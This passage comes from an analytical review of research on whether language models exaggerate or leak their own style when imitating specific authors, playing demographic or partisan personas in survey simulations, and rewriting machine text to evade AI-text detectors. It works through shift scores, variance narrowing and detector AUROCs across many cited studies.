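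Zeng and Nini's explanation is that the imitations were too varied. They contained a larger share of different words than the target's own writing and were harder to compress, which is a sign of less repetition. People reuse the same phrases, and even two colleagues will share some by chance, such as "let me know if". A method that looks for matching sequences finds fewer of them in a text that avoids repetition, so the text can look less like the target's writing than a colleague's email does. This could also be why most of the models copying Amazon reviewers reused so few sentences.

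LUAR is harder to interpret, but it may be reacting to signs of machine writing in general. The extra variety is either leakage or an undershoot on repetition. We can't tell which, because Zeng and Nini didn't measure how GPT-4o rewrites the same text with nobody to copy. Some habits of the source text's writer may also have leaked in, since all the imitations in a genre were rewrites of the same text.

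Leakage can even look like exaggeration. Zeng and Nini describe a 2025 experiment by Thompson and Ishihara in which ChatGPT, given one sample of a reviewer's writing to imitate, fell back on its own hyperbolic vocabulary. A model that gushes whoever it copies is like Lena, who used a lot of exclamation marks before she had heard of Tom, though a reader might mistake its gushing for a caricature of an enthusiastic customer.

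### Presidents and poets

To detect exaggeration, we need style markers that show whether an imitation has more or less of a trait than the original. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) reports several such markers for Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth. Three models from 2024 each wrote 3,000 tweets in the style of each politician and 300 poems in the style of each poet. The prompts gave a name and a topic but no writing samples.

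Alsadhan didn't have the models write without an author to copy, but we can use a method from the experiments on phonetic imitation. If a model starts from the same style whether it copies Trump or Obama, we can roughly estimate its shift score by dividing the gap between its two imitations by the gap between the real authors. The table uses the median for each author, leaving out markers on which the real authors barely differ and two readability formulas that largely duplicate a third.

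| Marker | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trump and Obama** | | | |
| Confidence | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.77 |
| Analytical language | 1.20 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| Ease of reading | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| **Whitman and Wordsworth** | | | |
| Sincerity | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Surprising wording | 0.11 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Ease of reading | 1.59 | 0.41 | −0.24 |
| Confidence | 1.28 | 0.23 | −0.81 |
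| Positive tone | 1.70 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

Ten of the 24 scores are above 1, and 14 are below it, including two where the model reversed the real difference. Texts by the same author vary so much on these markers that a score of 1.07 or 0.97 is not meaningfully different from 1. But the table shows that a single model can exaggerate one difference between two authors and nearly erase another. Models also differ from each other, since Claude overshot on only one of eight markers.

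The sincerity scores look like leakage, because the models apparently wrote in the same sincere manner whichever poet they were imitating. Software that counts types of words gave Whitman's real poems a median sincerity score of 60 out of 100 and Wordsworth's a median of 26. The models' imitations of both poets scored between 78 and 93.

Trump's and Obama's real tweets have the same median score for emotional tone, 20.23, probably because the software gives that score to tweets with no emotional words. All three models nevertheless made Obama's tweets much more positive than Trump's, with medians of 89 and 3 for Gemini, 78 and 34 for Claude, and 97 and 76 for GPT-4o. This gap seems to reflect the two presidents' public images, Obama's as hopeful and Trump's as angry. The models' tendency to write positively may also contribute, as Alsadhan suggests, which would explain why even GPT-4o's imitation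 of Trump is so positive.

However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models' tweets were all about economics and healthcare, while the real ones covered all the topics the two men tweeted about. On healthcare, Trump and Obama may have differed in tone as much as their imitations do.

Narrowing is easier to see. The middle half of Trump's real tweets spans 79 points on the tone scale, while the middle half of Gemini's imitations spans 19. Trump's tweets were sometimes furious and sometimes delighted, but Gemini's were mostly furious. Ease of reading is an even better example, because the models nearly matched Trump's median (64 to 66, compared with his 67), but the middle half of his tweets spans 37 points and theirs only 12 to 19. Across the four authors and three models, the imitations varied less than the originals in ease of reading in 11 of 12 comparisons.

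The imitations also had smaller vocabularies than the originals. Trump's 3,000 tweets contain about 5,100 different words, while each model's 3,000 imitations contain between 600 and 1,400, though some of that gap must come from restricting the imitations to two topics. The poems are a better test because their topics came from the originals. Whitman's 300 poems contain about 7,400 different words, compared with 6,900 for GPT-4o's imitations, 6,300 for Gemini's and 3,300 for Claude's.

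These figures are compatible with the finding that GPT-4o's imitations are too varied, because Zeng and Nini measured variety within each text, while these figures cover hundreds of texts together. A model can avoid repeating itself in one poem and then use much the same words in the next. An examiner might therefore notice too little repetition in a single disputed text but too much across fifty.

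### Training a model on the author

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen texts, brings imitations closer to the author's style. In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared it with prompting for 30 literary authors, using six authorship classifiers to score the imitations. GPT-4 with a prompt scored about 24 out of 100 for similarity to the right author, while a much smaller model fine-tuned on the authors' works scored 53.

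The fine-tuned model also copied far more from the author's training texts, with an overlap score of 40 compared with 4 for GPT-4. We can't say whether 40 is an overshoot without knowing how much a new passage by the same author would overlap with the old ones. But that much copying wasn't necessary. EDITORS, the new method in the title, steers training away from directions in the model's internal activity that mainly carry content, and it reduced the overlap to 27 while raising similarity slightly, to 57. Four of the six classifiers also used this method, which might have favoured EDITORS, but all six ranked the systems in the same order.

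In one passage, fine-tuning produced something close to parody. Asked for a scene about a stranded group in the style of the American novelist Hamlin Garland, the ordinary fine-tuned model wrote "we were together" three times in five sentences. Only two of the six classifiers attributed the passage to Garland. The repetition may exaggerate his plain style, or the model may just have got stuck in a loop.

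Closer imitation doesn't always require a lot of text by the target author. In *AuthorMix*, Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small add-ons for authors with plenty of surviving text, then learned how to blend them to match a new author from 16 short samples. The blend moved further towards the new author's style than GPT-5.1 did from the same samples, and it preserved the meaning about equally well. They had optimised the blend for the style score behind this comparison, but report that the result held up on measures they hadn't optimised.

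Trained systems sometimes seem to go too far in matching an author's length. *HyperStyler* (2026), which presents another system for rewriting text in an author's style, describes two typical failures. When the target wrote short, chatty reactions and the source was long and informative, the system left content out. When the target was expressive and the source was short, it added things the source didn't contain. Both errors go in the target's direction, which would make sense if the system treated "brief" or "elaborate" as a rule. But these are selected examples, and nobody compared their lengths with what the target would normally write.

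### Is exaggeration or leakage more common?

Leakage is more likely than overshoot. Some of the model's own style survived in nearly all of these experiments, while overshoot depended on the marker and the model. The most plausible exaggerations of style came from models given only a label or a name, such as "public speaking" or Donald Trump. When models were given samples, the one huge overshoot occurred when Gemini copied sentences. Perhaps a name brings up a stereotype, while samples show how often the author actually does something.

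The experiments don't establish this, because they also differed in what they measured. Researchers who gave models samples mostly measured distances, which can't reveal overshoot, so they may have missed some exaggeration. To find out, someone could have the same model copy the same authors from a name, from samples, and from both. They could also have it write on the same topics without copying anyone, then compare the results one marker at a time.

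For now, if a model wrote an email in Tom's name, it may have overdone the exclamation marks, especially if the prompt mentioned them, but the rest of the email will probably sound more like the model than like Tom. Knowing which model was used would also help someone trying to tell who wrote it. Gemini 3 Pro passed as the target about a third of the time, while four of its competitors almost never did, though all six models tested now have newer versions.

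## Do models playing a type of person turn into caricatures?

Language models that answer political questions as Democrats and Republicans usually put the two parties further apart than they really are. On other subjects, telling the model who it is supposed to be sometimes hardly changes its answers. This matters because researchers and companies increasingly use models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a persona, a short description of a person or type of person, and ask it to answer as that person would. Simulating a public with a few thousand personas costs much less than surveying real people.

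### Measuring caricature in a text

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed one of the first ways to measure caricature when models play a type of person. They had GPT-4 write forum comments on a topic as various types of person, and also simply as "a person". They then trained a program to tell each persona's comments from the default ones. If the program can't tell them apart, the persona made no visible difference, so there is no caricature.

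If it can, the next step is to measure exaggeration. For this, GPT-4 also wrote comments as the same type of person with no topic at all. Cheng and colleagues found the words that best separate these persona-only comments from the default comments on the topic. Those words define a direction in an embedding, running from the topic towards the persona. The score is

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{\text{comments} - \text{topic only}}{\text{persona only} - \text{topic only}}$$

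where each term is the average position of a set of comments along that direction.

This is the shift score with GPT-4's own writing as the target. A score of 1 means that comments supposedly about computers lean as far towards the persona as comments about nothing in particular. The calculation uses no human writing, so if real nonbinary people often mentioned their identity when discussing computers, GPT-4 could get a high score by imitating them well. The score measures how much the persona displaces the topic, which may or may not be an overshoot.

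GPT-4's forum comments scored highest for caricature when it wrote as someone nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern or conservative, and lowest when it wrote as a man or a woman. When it wrote about computers as a nonbinary person, for example, it made the comment about identity. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health led to more exaggeration than specific ones, presumably because they leave more room for the persona to shape the comment.

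A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. Asked to write as a woman, with no topic given, GPT-4 praised a new vacuum cleaner. The measure compares other comments with no-topic comments like this one, so the stereotype raises the score only if housework also turns up in comments about other things.

Stereotypes can also lead a model to infer a person's group from their traits. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) asked models to invent people who had given particular answers to a personality questionnaire. The researchers then changed the answers to maximise "psychoticism", which, despite its name, has more to do with being tough-minded and unconventional than with mental illness. The share of nonbinary people among those GPT-4o invented rose from 29% to 89%, but for GPT-3.5 it stayed below 1%.

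### Simulated partisans and real ones

Surveys provide the human comparison that CoMPosT lacks. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) used three surveys of Americans. A model was told each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then answered the same questions. Dividing the gap between the parties in the model's answers by the gap in the real answers gives an approximate shift score, as with the imitations of Trump and Obama.

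The result was above 1 in all seven combinations of model and survey, ranging from 1.39 to 2.23. When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people in the same way, they got between 0.98 and 1.09. Models overshoot much more consistently here than when they copy an author's style. The newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had the widest gap, but it was given only one of the surveys and answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have encouraged it to keep giving answers typical of the persona's group.

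The simulated respondents also overreacted to the news. In one of the surveys, some people saw news stories on subjects such as crime or health care before giving their views on government spending. Stories on the relevant subject moved real people's answers by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. For two of the models, the shifts were larger, at 0.64 for Qwen and 0.45 for Gemma. If the baseline is the answers of people who saw no story, the shift scores are about 6 and 4.5, but these ratios are imprecise because the human effect is so small.

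Models may have learned some of this exaggeration from people. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Republicans averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale of environmental attitudes and Democrats averaged 4.15, a gap of 0.42. Democrats guessed that Republicans would average 2.16, which implies a gap of about 2 points. Republicans guessed that Democrats would average 3.96, which slightly understates the gap. The representativeness model of stereotypes predicts that both sides will exaggerate, so it explains the Democrats' guess but not the Republicans'.

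### Exaggerated averages and missing variety

People use "caricature" both for overshoot in a group's average and for narrowing within the group, but either error can occur without the other. Suppose a town asks five cyclists and five drivers to rate a planned bike lane from 0 to 10, and then tries three simulations:

| | Cyclists | Drivers | Gap between averages | Standard deviation within each group | Variation explained by group |
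|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 33% |
| Exaggerated averages | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1.4 | 67% |
| Missing variety | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 71% |
| Both errors | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 91% |

In the simulation with exaggerated averages, cyclists still disagree with one another as much as real ones do. The simulation with missing variety has exactly the right averages, so its shift score is 1, but hardly anyone in it departs from the group's view. In both, group membership explains about twice as much of the variation as it should, so a researcher who reports only that figure can't tell which error caused it.

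Real models differ in how they combine these errors. On the survey that Bang and colleagues gave to all three models, the results were as follows, with 1 as the human value:

| Model | Gap between parties | Standard deviation within parties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.76 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 |

Qwen and Gemma exaggerated the gap between the parties by about the same amount, but Qwen's partisans varied nearly as much as real ones, while Gemma's varied only slightly more than half as much.

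The two errors can also hide each other. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 personas from real respondents to a survey in 28 European countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about the respondent, including 21 personal values, and the models answered 15 other survey questions. The facts explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers. In the models' answers, they explained an amount of variation equal to 62% of the real people's total for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The remaining variation was 81% of that total for people but only about 25% and 15% for the models.

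Overall, Gemini's answers therefore varied 87% as much as real ones. Someone who checked only this figure would find little wrong, because the extra differences between types of people almost made up for the missing differences within each type. Some of the extra variation may be in the wrong direction, since Suchecki and Florès found that the models exaggerated certain differences and played down others.

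Simulated answers that vary too little make a biased simulation look trustworthy, because they seem to give a precise estimate of the average. In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026), GPT-3.5 simulated Americans' ratings for 33 questions in a national election survey. Treating the simulated answers as real gave a margin of error that included the true average in only 3% of cases.

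The variety of a model's answers also depends on how researchers ask for them. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, simulated 29 real tests in which a total of 2,073 people had chosen between designs for apps and websites. They measured variety from 0, when everyone picks the same design, to 1, when the choices are evenly split. The average was 0.86 for real participants, 0.28 when GPT-4.1 played one participant at a time, and 0.93 when it answered for a whole audience in batches of 20. A model evidently adds variety when it has to produce a whole group's answers, and in this case it made them more varied than real people's.

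### Which details cause the exaggeration?

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Bisbee and colleagues, in which simulated answers resembled real ones on average, but the simulated members of each party were more partisan than real members. Michailidis and colleagues investigated which parts of a persona cause this exaggeration and whether it affects how simulated people treat one another.

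The researchers based 500 personas on respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey and put them on a simulated version of Twitter. At each of 5,000 steps, one persona read ten posts and could repost one, share a news story or do nothing. After reposting, it decided whether to follow the post's author. The researchers ran the simulation ten times per setting, mainly with GPT-4o mini. Three other models gave similar results.

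The full personas included the person's party, their 2020 vote, and lists of what they loved and hated. Michailidis and colleagues removed these one after another but always kept the person's ideology, such as "slightly liberal". Before the simulation, they asked each persona to rate both parties from 0 to 100 and to say whether each party's members were honest, selfish and so on.

| Persona | Own party's rating minus the other's | Judgements of character | Following across party lines |
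|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points above the survey | Nearly all good for own party, bad for the other | Almost none |
| No love and hate lists | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Almost none |
| Party removed too | Below the survey | Less one-sided | Republicans close to real Twitter users |
| Vote removed too | Further below | Less one-sided | Democrats also close |

The love and hate lists show how a persona can turn a tendency into a rule. Each persona described the person as loving any party or organisation they had rated 90 or more, and hating any they had rated 10 or less. It therefore didn't distinguish someone who gave the other party a 10 from someone who gave it a 0. Michailidis and colleagues add that surveys record opinions on subjects people seldom think about, whereas a persona repeats those opinions every time the model acts.

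No version of the persona matched reality on every measure. In the versions where Democrats followed enough Republicans, both parties' feelings about each other were too mild. The Twitter benchmarks are also imperfect, because they come from state legislators and users who follow politicians, who are probably more partisan than most people. A simulation that matches them may still be too divided to represent ordinary users.

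Removing the same statements only from the short biographies that the personas showed one another had little effect. The network split because of each persona's statements about its own user, not how the others appeared. Adding a line unrelated to politics, "You love soccer" for half the personas and "You hate soccer" for the other half, left them just as divided by party.

### When personas help, and when they do nothing

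Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* that better personas make a simulation more realistic. They had DeepSeek-V3 fill in a personality questionnaire as 600 people of various ages, then compared the average scores at each age with those of real people. The distance from the human averages was 70 with profiles that the model had expanded from census data. It fell to 63 when they told the model not to seem perfect, to 51 when the model wrote each profile like a novelist, and to 24 when the profiles described characters from published fiction.

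Bai and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that detailed, realistic profiles are all a simulation needs. The largest improvement came from switching to entirely different characters, so it may have little to do with detail. On extraversion, the distance grew from 21 to 31 over the first three stages before falling to 14. The model's people were originally too agreeable, too conscientious and too calm, which isn't caricature and looks like the model's usual manner as an assistant carrying over. Averages by age also don't show whether people of the same age differ enough.

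In some experiments, the persona hardly mattered. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two fairly small models facts about Americans, such as their age, income and religion. The models' answers to most of the 31 questions barely changed, and those that did change often moved further from the real respondents' answers. In the design tests, GPT-4.1's choices differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks with detailed personas and 46% with featureless ones.

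Suchecki and Florès found that their models relied most on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question, which may explain why politics is different. When the researchers withheld the most influential fact, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. A party label bears directly on a question about taxes, so the model has something to exaggerate. Someone's age and education have little to do with which icon they will prefer, so the model answers much as it would without them.

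Adding detail to a persona helps only if it makes individuals differ in a lasting way. Bang and colleagues tried the usual remedies of adding a life story, asking for diversity and raising the temperature, but with Qwen these mostly made the answers more random. Real people asked again ten days later switched to the other side of the scale's midpoint 8.1% of the time, while simulated people switched 15 to 18% of the time. Giving each persona some stable quirks worked better. For example, a persona might be more conservative than most of their party on climate change but more liberal on banking. Combined with adjustments to match each party's real answers, these quirks made Qwen's respondents about as consistent as people, without linking their views on unrelated issues much too closely.

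### Can caricature expose a simulated respondent?

A caricatured answer is very weak evidence of whether a particular respondent is real, because some people do agree with their party about everything. Political scientists have long found that such consistency is concentrated among people who follow politics closely, and these people also answer surveys.

Suppose a survey has 14 political questions and a simulated Democrat takes the party's side on each with a probability of 95%. The chance of a perfect score is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. If every real Democrat took the party's side with a probability of 70%, only 0.7% of them would get a perfect score, so the likelihood ratio of simulated to real would be about 72. But if one real Democrat in ten is as loyal as the simulated ones and the rest stay at 70%, about 5.5% get a perfect score and the ratio drops to 9. Adding more questions can never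 raise it above 10, because that tenth of real Democrats gets perfect scores as often as the simulated ones do.

A whole sample is much easier to judge. About 49 of 100 simulated Democrats would have perfect scores, compared with 5 or 6 of 100 real ones. In the surveys that Bang and colleagues used, opinions on unrelated subjects such as climate policy and veterans' health care were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated respondents as among real people. Even after the researchers adjusted the simulated answers to match each party's real answers, the correlations on one survey were still 1.2 times as strong as among real people for Qwen and twice as strong for Gemma. This check requires a comparable sample of real people, though, and can't pick out a few simulated respondents among hundreds of real ones.

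The same difficulty arises when models play people in conversation. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 role-played disputes between people with disputes between two copies of a model. In each, a buyer and a seller argued over a sports jersey bought online for a sick nephew. The models were told their characters' personality traits, such as whether they were agreeable. More agreeable characters got worse deals in all three models tested, but no personality trait significantly predicted how well the people did. People who scored high on neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, a pattern the models did not reproduce.

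The models may have treated "agreeable" as an instruction to give in. But there were fewer human disputes than simulated ones, so a weak effect of agreeableness among people could have gone unnoticed. Kwon and colleagues also did not test whether anyone could tell the models from the people. This kind of caricature would be a poor clue in a single conversation, because an agreeable person who settles for a bad deal is believable. It becomes visible only when agreeable people do so across many conversations.

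Respondents' explanations may be more revealing than their opinions. In the design tests, GPT often gave general praise followed by a general complaint, or singled out a button that was the same in every version. Real participants mentioned their feelings and sometimes said they disliked all the options, which the models never did. Most of the models' habits are leakage rather than caricature. Kuric and colleagues suggest that these habits could help expose fake respondents, but they haven't tested them as a detector.

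## Does machine text rewritten to look human go past human writing?

Rewritten machine text sometimes goes past human writing, but the clearest reported case is partly due to a model repeating itself. Several companies sell "humanizers", which rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Here the target is human writing in general rather than one person's style, and the baseline is the machine text before rewriting.

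### What detectors measure

Many detectors look at how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a language model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/5 and 1/100. Their product is 1/10,000, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. The perplexity would be the same if each word had been one of ten equally likely choices. Language models favour likely words, so a low perplexity suggests machine text.

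Some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever is writing. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested two detectors that go beyond plain perplexity. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions for the same text are under another model. Fast-DetectGPT builds on an earlier method that Paneru describes, which relies on the fact that small random changes usually make machine text less probable but don't consistently do this to human text.

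Other detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. They can pick up on almost any difference between the two, including layout. When Wang and colleagues removed the line breaks from their texts, the AUROC of one such classifier, RADAR, rose from 0.65 to 0.72 on humanized text.

A third approach is to measure style directly. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) counted 66 features, mostly grammatical, in texts by people and six language models. A program using only these counts misclassified 4% of the machine texts as human and 10% of the human texts as machine. But in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found that human texts edited by a model were much harder to tell from human writing by style than texts a model had written itself.

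Perplexity detectors flag text only for being too predictable, so they score text that is less predictable than human writing as especially human. Wang and colleagues had two recent models rewrite 38 passages of US government prose in a deliberately machine-like style. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both scored the rewrites as more human than the originals, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39.

### Favoured words and heavy nouns

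Machine prose overuses certain words. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts.

These words have also spread through published research. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, tracked 31 of them, including "delve" and "underscore", in the abstracts of engineering articles. In 2025 they made up 55.4 of every 10,000 words, about twice the 27.0 predicted by the trend before ChatGPT. A similar shift appears in Korean, where 12.2% of abstracts in 2026 contained a verb meaning "go beyond", four times what the earlier trend predicted (*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, 2026). Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications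 through excess vocabulary*, estimated from similar excesses in word use that models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

The words that suggest machine writing change over time. In journals from the publisher MDPI, the share of abstracts containing "delve" fell from 0.3% in 2024 to 0.1% in 2025, while "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). Either newer models use "delve" less, or authors have learned to delete it.

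Grammar may be harder to clean up than vocabulary. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did. It also used twice as many nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"). These habits also appear when models edit people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models that revised people's essays increased the number of adjectives by 57 to 90% and cut pronouns by 40 to 60%.

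### Overshoot or house style?

A model that exceeds the human average on some feature hasn't necessarily overshot, because it may not have started below that average. Before a company trains a model to follow instructions, the model continues whatever text it receives. Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 models at this stage used most features at close to human rates, and that the versions trained to follow instructions were much further from those rates. So the training moved the models away from human writing, not towards it and past it. If the baseline is the model before this training, it is so close to human writing that the shift score means little.

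The training may still exaggerate the tastes of the people who rate a model's answers. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that human evaluators prefer texts containing words that language models overuse. A model that learns from their choices could use those words far more than the evaluators would.

Another possibility is that models exaggerate formal writing. If so, other formal words should have become more common too. Cokyasar tracked four formal words that don't appear in published lists of words typical of model text, including "moreover" and "holistic", and their use fell 16% below trend.

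Comparing genres provides a better test. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models used too many ordinary nouns in conversation and fiction but too few in academic writing. A model that caricatured each genre would presumably do the opposite, since academic prose uses far more nouns than conversation. The pattern suggests that models use a single style across genres. That doesn't explain every feature, though, because nearly all the models used too many nominalizations even in academic writing.

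The experiment by Reinhart and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave each model about 500 words by a person and asked it to continue in the same style. The instruction-trained models kept to their own noun-heavy style, even when continuing a television script. These models are like Lena, whose ordinary emails have more exclamation marks than Tom's. A humanizer is meant to remove this style, and it overshoots if it removes too much.

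### Paneru's experiment

Paneru had two Llama models rewrite human passages from academic, technical and creative writing in a formal, machine-like style, then used the resulting 25,140 pairs of passages to train three other models to turn the machine version back into the human one. Two of them, BART-base and BART-large, are fairly small models whose original training involved repairing damaged text. The third, Mistral-7B, is a chatbot-style model 17 times the size of BART-large. Paneru compared the three models' rewrites of 1,390 new passages with the human originals on 11 markers.

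The table gives averages per passage. BART-base is missing because Paneru trained it on at most 128 passages, just to check that the software worked. Mistral's shift scores are recalculated here without the cap of 2 that Paneru applied.

| Marker | Machine input | BART-large | Mistral-7B | Human original | BART-large's shift score | Mistral's shift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 41.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 50.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
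| Sentences | 2.41 | 3.41 | 5.84 | 3.78 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Letters per word | 5.84 | 5.09 | 5.16 | 5.09 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Different words ÷ all words | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.510 | 0.783 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Contractions | 0.00 | 0.097 | 0.383 | 0.166 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Question marks | 0.035 | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.084 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.065 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Commas | 3.38 | 2.58 | 4.43 | 2.66 | 1.1 | −1.5 |
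| Variance of sentence length | 18.4 | 46.9 | 56.5 | 37.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Reading ease | 14.1 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 46.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| School grade level | 17.8 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Paneru counts five markers on which Mistral overshot, but it also overshot on a sixth, question marks. Mistral's rewrites had more than twice as many contractions as the human originals. BART-large came very close to human writing on several markers, including word length and reading ease, but overshot on the variance of sentence length.

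Apart from the length of its rewrites, BART-large undershot most on question marks, exclamation marks and contractions, which are all rare. Sharpening would explain this, because it makes rare features rarer.

### Does the excess hold up?

Much of Mistral's excess comes from the length of its rewrites. They are about half as long again as the originals, so they have more room for punctuation and contractions. Dividing the averages by the average number of words gives a fairer, though approximate, comparison:

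| | Machine input | Mistral-7B | Human original | Mistral's shift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions per 100 words | 0 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Question marks per 100 words | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| Exclamation marks per 100 words | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| Commas per 100 words | 8.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Words per sentence | 17.4 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 1.0 |

Question marks now undershoot instead of overshooting, and commas no longer move in the wrong direction. Contractions still overshoot, but by much less. Mistral used roughly one every 200 words, and the human writers one every 300.

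The low variety of Mistral's vocabulary may reflect a more basic problem, which is that it finished the rewrite and then repeated parts of it. Multiplying variety by length gives about 40 different words per passage for both Mistral and the human writers, but Mistral's passages were 78 words long and the human ones were 51. Repetition would also add contractions if the repeated sentences contained any.

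Perplexity supports the same conclusion. Under GPT-2, an old language model, the human originals had a perplexity of 23.7, BART-large's rewrites 27.2 and Mistral's only 9.0. Repetition lowers perplexity because it makes text easier to predict. A detector based on perplexity would probably catch Mistral's rewrites easily, but Paneru didn't test any detectors or ask anyone to read the rewrites.

Mistral also trained on only about 4,000 passages, while BART-large went through all 25,140 pairs five times. Mistral's rewrites could therefore be the result of poor training rather than exaggeration of human writing.

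The machine input is also artificial. Paneru instructed the Llama models to avoid contractions, so the baseline of zero is partly an artefact, although *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) notes that machine text often avoids them anyway. This baseline doesn't create the overshoot, since Mistral's score would have been higher, at about 1.7, if the input had contained 0.1 contractions per 100 words and the rewrites had stayed the same. But the instructions limit what the experiment shows about ordinary machine text, because the rewriting models learned to undo an exaggerated version of it.

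Finally, Mistral's own habits may have contributed. The shift score is measured from Llama's text, but Mistral had its own style before this training. Having the original Mistral rewrite the same passages would test this. If it already used too many contractions, the excess would be leakage from its earlier style.

### Other attempts to sound human

Wang and colleagues' test of a humanizer on government prose shows how much the answer depends on what a detector measures. They started with 92 human passages, made a machine-styled draft of each, and had the humanizer rewrite the drafts. The table shows how well each detector distinguished the human originals from the drafts and from the humanized versions. One of the detectors, Jev, is a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers, and they asked it who had produced the text.

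| Detector | AUROC on drafts | AUROC on humanized versions |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The humanized text scored as more human on Jev and RADAR but more machine-like on the two predictability detectors. The drafts were already about as predictable as the originals, so almost any change in predictability was likely to move them further away. This isn't overshoot, but it could easily happen when a humanizer changes a marker that didn't need fixing.

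More recent models may overdo informality when asked for it. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), German students wrote short messages on current topics, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages on the same topics as if for a group chat with friends or family. The models' messages relied more on verbs than the students' did and had a more varied vocabulary. Since machine prose normally relies on nouns, the verbs look like an overcorrection, while the varied vocabulary looks like leakage of the models' usual style. But Laubrock didn't measure how the models write about these topics when they aren't asked to be informal. The students also knew they were writing for a university course, so their messages may have been stiffer than real chats.

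Students also pointed out what still sounded artificial, and the models revised some of the messages in response. People could still distinguish machine messages from human ones, with an AUROC of 0.82. But a classifier that Laubrock trained on newspaper articles did worse than chance on the chats, with scores corresponding to an AUROC of about 0.37. Evidently, some features that suggest a newspaper article was written by a machine suggest that a chat message was written by a person.

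Other findings conflict on how much of the difference training can remove. In a 2025 experiment by Dawkins and colleagues, summarised in Alex Reinhart's reading list *llm style*, training models on tweets greatly reduced the grammatical differences between the models' tweets and human ones. Pagan and Törnberg (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found that models' text remained easy to distinguish from human text, especially by its emotional tone, even after adjustments to make it more human.

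### What readers notice

Most people are bad at recognising machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a machine had written each self-description. They were right 50 to 52% of the time.

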